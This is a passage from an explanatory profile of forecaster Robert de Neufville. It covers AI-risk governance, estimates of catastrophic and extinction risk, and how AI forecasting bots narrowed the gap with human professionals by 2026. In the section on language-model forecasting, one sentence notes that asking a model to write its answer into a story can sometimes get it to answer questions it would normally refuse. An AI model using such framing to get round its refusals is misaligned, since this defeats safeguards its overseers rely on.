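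Two other distinctions help explain why some problems are harder than others. The first is the type of good involved. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A software subscription is excludable but not rivalrous, so a company can charge for it and serve everyone who pays. Safety from an AI catastrophe is not excludable, because it also protects people who paid nothing toward it. The second distinction is whether success depends mainly on one actor or needs contributions from many. A single laboratory could publish a safety technique for everyone, but a ban on a dangerous system may fail if one developer ignores it.

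In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, de Neufville (2021) described three kinds of solution: government regulation, private markets and community self-organization. In the invented race, each would have to make rushing at least 12 points less attractive. A government could fine developers who rush. Customers could pay more for systems they trust, or developers could agree on standards and shun anyone who broke them.

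All three have obvious limits. No government can fine a rival state's laboratories, and an agreement among developers is hard to enforce if they cannot see what the others are doing. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* describes protection from such risks as a global public good that markets undersupply. De Neufville and Baum recommended a mixture of solutions and said governance should take account of how open developers are about their technology. This advice is sensible but general, and de Neufville acknowledged that systems for particular problems still had to be designed.

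### Lessons from other risks, and why leaders neglect them

In *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks* (2022), Baum, de Neufville, Barrett and Gary Ackerman looked for guidance in the history of four better-studied dangers. The book chapter appeared a few months after de Neufville left GCRI. He had introduced it in a GCRI post of the same title.

Biotechnology, like AI, is both risky and useful. The authors considered the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists discussed the safety of combining genetic material from different organisms, and the continuing dispute over gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Nuclear weapons resemble AI in their military importance, and the race to build the first bomb is one model of an AI race. The authors' example from global warming was fossil fuel companies that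 played down the danger of their products. Asteroids once had what the authors call a high "giggle factor", but policymakers learned to take them seriously.

The chapter's first general lesson is that the severity of a risk may not be enough to make anyone act. The second is that people's incentives and culture influence how they see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain. The third is that efforts to reduce a risk often depend on support from those who stand to lose from them, and on wider social and political conditions. This last lesson may explain why asteroids were easier to deal with than global warming. Hardly anyone loses money when astronomers track asteroids, whereas cutting emissions threatens some of the world's largest companies.

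De Neufville told the Future of Life Institute that distrust of climate science was partly a deliberate strategy by people with an interest in fossil fuels, and that GCRI had considered how the same thing might happen with AI. He said people with money at stake could try to discredit the risks and might sincerely believe their own reassurances, because "nobody really wants to believe" that the source of their income is harmful.

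Elected leaders have a similar problem with rare disasters, since they get no credit for preventing one. De Neufville thinks business leaders have the same problem, because preparing for rare risks may do little for quarterly profits. Infectious disease experts had warned for years about a scenario close to Covid, yet governments in several countries were slow to respond. He expected governments to build new institutions after the pandemic and neglect them within a generation.

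This is a political scientist's explanation, in that it does not require leaders to be stupid or badly informed. He wants governments to have more incentive to prepare but is wary of handing decisions to experts, who might serve their own interests without realizing it. He did not say how to create the right incentives.

### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Critics can reasonably object that estimates of catastrophic risk are too uncertain to use. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard that might threaten civilization or human survival. They judged the methods behind the claims on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness for policy, and found no single best method.

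Some of Beard and colleagues' evidence counts against decomposition. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model, in which a laboratory infection has to occur and then escape control, to estimate the risk that gain-of-function research on influenza would cause a pandemic. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues also found that Hellman had openly chosen his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist, and that researchers kept citing poor estimates when better ones existed.

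Beard and colleagues still supported estimating risks because they thought governments and researchers needed numbers to decide which dangers deserve the most attention. They wanted wider use of structured methods for collecting expert judgment, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

A more basic objection is that analysts may not know whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* gives the example of reducing nuclear arsenals, which could be good or bad overall. A precise estimate of the present risk would not settle that question.

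In a 2020 reply to Beard and colleagues, Baum argued that decisions only sometimes require a probability and that better estimates generally take more work. The 2018 nuclear paper supports both points. It insists that quantifying the risk is not "doomed to hopeless guesswork", but it also argues that a model could suggest remedies before anyone had filled in the numbers, and that trying different values could then show which uncertainties mattered most.

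The case for acting without an estimate of the risk of nuclear war is strongest when a precaution is easy and has little downside. In 1995 Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian scientific rocket might be a missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but nobody had told the crews. Passing on such messages is worthwhile whether the yearly risk of war is one in 200 or one in 5,000. Keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice is a harder choice, because it may deter an attack but also makes a mistaken launch more likely. To decide whether to do it, a government has to compare the probabilities of an attack and a mistaken launch, however roughly.

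## His newsletter and his views on artificial intelligence

De Neufville started *Telling the Future* in early 2022, soon after leaving GCRI. The grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for his writing that year, and he also asks readers to support the newsletter. By late April, Metaculus was introducing him as the newsletter's author in its audio series, The Metaculus Journal (2022). De Neufville says the newsletter now has more than 1,000 subscribers. Dan Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Philip Tetlock, recommends it to people who want to forecast better. So does Good Judgment, though de Neufville has forecast for the company and it has an interest in his success.

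The newsletter has sections on forecasting, American politics, international politics, economics, AI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). De Neufville filed three posts under AI in 2023, three in 2024 and six in 2025, on subjects including weather models and the economy. In the first half of 2026 he wrote mainly about politics, including Donald Trump, the Democrats' chances of retaking the Senate and the international order. Only one post from that period, *Something Big*, had AI in its title or subtitle.

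He also interviews people for the newsletter's podcast, in episodes that usually last 30 to 60 minutes. His guests have included Tom Liptay on scoring forecasts, Peter Wildeford on forecasting AI progress and Seva Gunitsky on personal rule in world politics. On his earlier podcast, *NonProphets*, de Neufville talked with two co-hosts who were also superforecasters. The three reunited for a holiday episode in December 2025.

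### AGI and the companies building it

De Neufville's views on the pace of AI progress have changed as the technology has advanced. In 2020 he told the Future of Life Institute that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was too aggressive about how fast things would change. Kurzweil expects computing power to keep growing exponentially and has long predicted that AI will match human intelligence by 2029. That date is still three years away, so it is too early to say who was right, but Kurzweil's prediction looks much less extreme now than it did in 2020.

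By early 2025 de Neufville expected much more from AI. He told Policy Prompt that there was a good chance of a breakthrough that would transform society within three to five years, or between early 2028 and early 2030. He doubted that anyone would build a "God-like" AI, but the two views are compatible, since AI could transform society by doing most office work without being close to all-powerful. By the standards he applies to pundits, his prediction of a breakthrough is an opinion and not a forecast, because "a good chance" could mean 40% or 80% and he did not define the breakthrough precisely enough for anyone to say later whether it had happened.

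In the same interview he discounted what the heads of AI companies say about AGI, because they are raising money. Five years earlier he had worried that people with money at stake in AI would play down its dangers, as fossil fuel companies did with global warming. Both suspicions make sense, because a company seeking investors benefits if they believe its technology will be both enormously powerful and safe. But an executive who has a reason to exaggerate can still be right about how long AGI will take, so it is worth looking for other evidence.

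Other evidence is hard to turn into a probability. AGI has no base rate and no agreed test. A forecasting question needs a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, and forecasters who expect the same machines in 2030 could put the chance of AGI by then at 20% or 80% because they define it differently. One might count a system that passes a set of written exams, while another might require one that can run a company.

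A forecaster can avoid this problem by asking about narrower events, such as a score on a particular test or a company's revenue. Those questions have clear answers, but someone then has to decide what the answers imply about AGI, which brings back much of the original disagreement.

### Superforecasters and the end of the world

In July 2023 de Neufville published a post called *Forecasting the End of the World*, subtitled "New estimates of p(doom)". P(doom) is the probability of a catastrophe that destroys humanity, usually one caused by AI. That month the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, had published the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the most ambitious attempt to collect such estimates.

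The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological risks. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed the questions in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000.

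The superforecasters were much less worried than the experts. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organizers' summary, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and months of argument did little to bring their estimates closer.

| Median chance of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
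|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| From AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| From nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about one in 260, and the experts put it at one in 33. Good Judgment's platform would have rounded the superforecasters' estimate to zero.

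The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of about eight for 2100, about 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030, which suggests they disagreed about how soon AI could become dangerous as well as how dangerous it would be. But very small probabilities are hard to estimate, and the 2030 figures may reflect little more than arbitrary choices among tiny numbers.

Nobody can yet score forecasts about extinction in 2100, but the tournament also asked about nearer events, and the superforecasters did badly on one of them. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, a compiled reference page. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On the scale from 0 to 1, the superforecasters' forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, slightly worse than the score for de Neufville's 97% forecast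 for Hillary Clinton.

One miss proves little about a group's skill, but this one affects how far to trust the extinction estimates. The risk depends on how likely someone is to build an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and how likely that AI is to then do so. Forecasters who underestimated the pace of progress probably set the first probability too low for 2030 or 2050. The error matters less for 2100, because many of them may have expected such an AI by then anyway. Faster progress could still raise the second probability by leaving less time to work out how to control the technology. The olympiad result is therefore a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' lowest figures, but it does not show that the experts' 3% is right.

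These are figures for groups, and they do not reveal what de Neufville himself thinks the risk is.

### People against machines

De Neufville has written more about whether AI could do his own job, forecasting, than about the olympiad. In 2020 he told the Future of Life Institute that people were still better forecasters than AI, which was uncontroversial at the time, more than two years before ChatGPT. In October 2024 he asked in a headline whether AI could compete with human forecasters, and answered in the subtitle, "It looks like not yet". He was firmer in *Language Models Still Can't Forecast*, published on July 31, 2025, where he wrote that the best models "still can't compete with the best human forecasters" on social and political questions.

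He had good evidence for this. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a paper from the same month, tested leading language models against people whom Metaculus recognizes for their results in earlier tournaments. The models did worse than these experts, though the best models may have matched the average user of a forecasting site.

The researcher also asked the models to write their forecasts into a story, a technique that can sometimes get a model to answer a question it would normally refuse, such as a request for a medical diagnosis. The models became less accurate, although they had the same news articles as before. A human forecaster's estimate would presumably not depend on whether a character in a script was giving it, so the result was a reason to doubt that the models were working through the evidence as a person would.

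Metaculus's own contests supported the same conclusion. The site compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, which are programs that use language models to research questions and submit forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) listed the bot team's scores since the comparisons began. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant? |
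|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, p is the probability the professionals gave it, and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of −20 means that when the bots gave the actual outcome 50%, the professionals gave it about 61%. That was the gap when de Neufville wrote his July 2025 post. It was the widest in the series and had been growing, so he could not have predicted from these results that the bots were about to catch up.

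On November 13, 2025, de Neufville released an interview with Toby Shevlane, who runs the AI forecasting company Mantic. Shevlane predicted that within a few months it would "no longer be clear" that systems like his were worse than human professionals. He had an interest in saying so, but he was right. Metaculus published its spring 2026 comparison of professionals and bots under the title *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

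### Changing his mind

De Neufville reversed his position in *Tetlock Among the Machines* on August 22, 2026. He quoted his claim from the previous summer, said it had probably been true then, and wrote that AI forecasters were now close to human performance.

De Neufville had thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they did not seem to produce original insights near the limits of human knowledge. He accepted that this objection no longer held after they solved important open problems in mathematics. He also thought forecasting agents were no longer merely "roleplaying" and could reason through a question as a skilled person would.

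De Neufville also changed his view of human judgment. Life experience gives people a feel for how things tend to go, which language models lack. He used to think this mattered a great deal, but he now believes forecasters often rely on judgment because the proper analysis would take too long. An AI agent doesn't need this shortcut because it can look up a historical base rate for almost every part of a question. He estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

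For one question in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, an agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDFs. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A person could have done either, but few would bother for a single question. De Neufville's own record fits this argument quite well. He regretted not consulting databases of past wars before Russia invaded Ukraine, and an agent could have searched them in minutes. His 97% forecast for Clinton fits it less well, because he had reasoned badly, and more reading would not necessarily have fixed that.

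He still sees weaknesses in the agents, which have trouble with some web pages, especially those that rely on JavaScript. He expects that to be fairly easy to fix. They also misapply probability at times, rely too much on their own reasoning and miss connections that a person would notice. He expects these problems to be harder to fix but not impossible, and points out that human forecasters have them too.

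The agent in his two examples belongs to Preseen, an AI forecasting company. De Neufville says in the post that he has been working with the company, and he ends by recommending several of its forecasts. He therefore has a professional interest in readers taking AI forecasters seriously, as he had in the value of human forecasters when he forecast for Good Judgment. His argument is still worth hearing, but the contest results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on his word.

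### How close the contest is

One of those results came from ForecastBench, a benchmark the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, meaning that the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The superforecasters' median forecast still topped the table the institute posted.

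Scoring such a contest is hard because the benchmark issues new questions every two weeks, so forecasters answer different sets, some easier than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that the benchmark's rankings no longer use plain Brier scores for this reason. The benchmark also gives some models, but not others, the current prediction market price. A model that sees the price can do well by staying close to it, in which case its score would reflect the traders' judgment.

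AI won more clearly in the Metaculus Cup. Preseen's agent came third in the spring 2026 cup. On August 20, two days before de Neufville's post, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. AI systems finished in the top two places when it ended in September, the first time an AI had won the cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville had warned that results like these were closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. When many bots enter a contest, the top finisher has probably benefited from luck as well as skill.

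Metaculus's summer comparison is a stricter test, and it ended in a statistical tie. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 50.13% chance instead of 50%. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time.

A statistical tie does not prove that the teams are equal. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either the professionals or the bots could be about six points better. That would be a modest advantage, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 50% chance and a 53% chance. The results do rule out anything like the 20-point gap of 2025.

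The best human forecasters also did better than the team scores suggest. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the previous comparison. Adding more bots did not help: a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so anyone using AI forecasts still has to know which systems are good.

Others have gone further than de Neufville, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who had announced the change seven weeks before him. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical system as an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through lengthy research. Alexander had met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed him, but the founder had a product to promote, and founders whose AI lost money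 don't publicize their results. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models were only about six months behind the specialized systems.

### What AI forecasts could be used for

De Neufville now thinks the real challenge may be working out how to use accurate forecasts, which was also his earlier complaint about bare probabilities. A decision maker also has to compare many possible courses of action, and asking a panel of people about each one is usually too slow and expensive. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville hopes AI will be able to answer such questions in detail for anyone who asks, which would make forecasting "a tool everyone can use".

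This hope depends on AI systems making good conditional forecasts, an ability that the contests have not measured. Officials need forecasts of this kind, which de Neufville recommends, to compare policies. Alexander puts them first on his list of things that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do, giving the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts are as hard to score for a machine as for a person, so a system could give bad advice based on them for years without lowering its score.

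Long-range questions are also hard to check. One of the Preseen forecasts that de Neufville follows is about whether the NASDAQ index will fall at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030. An agent can research the history of crashes far more thoroughly than he can, but both earned their reputations in contests that were mostly about much nearer events.
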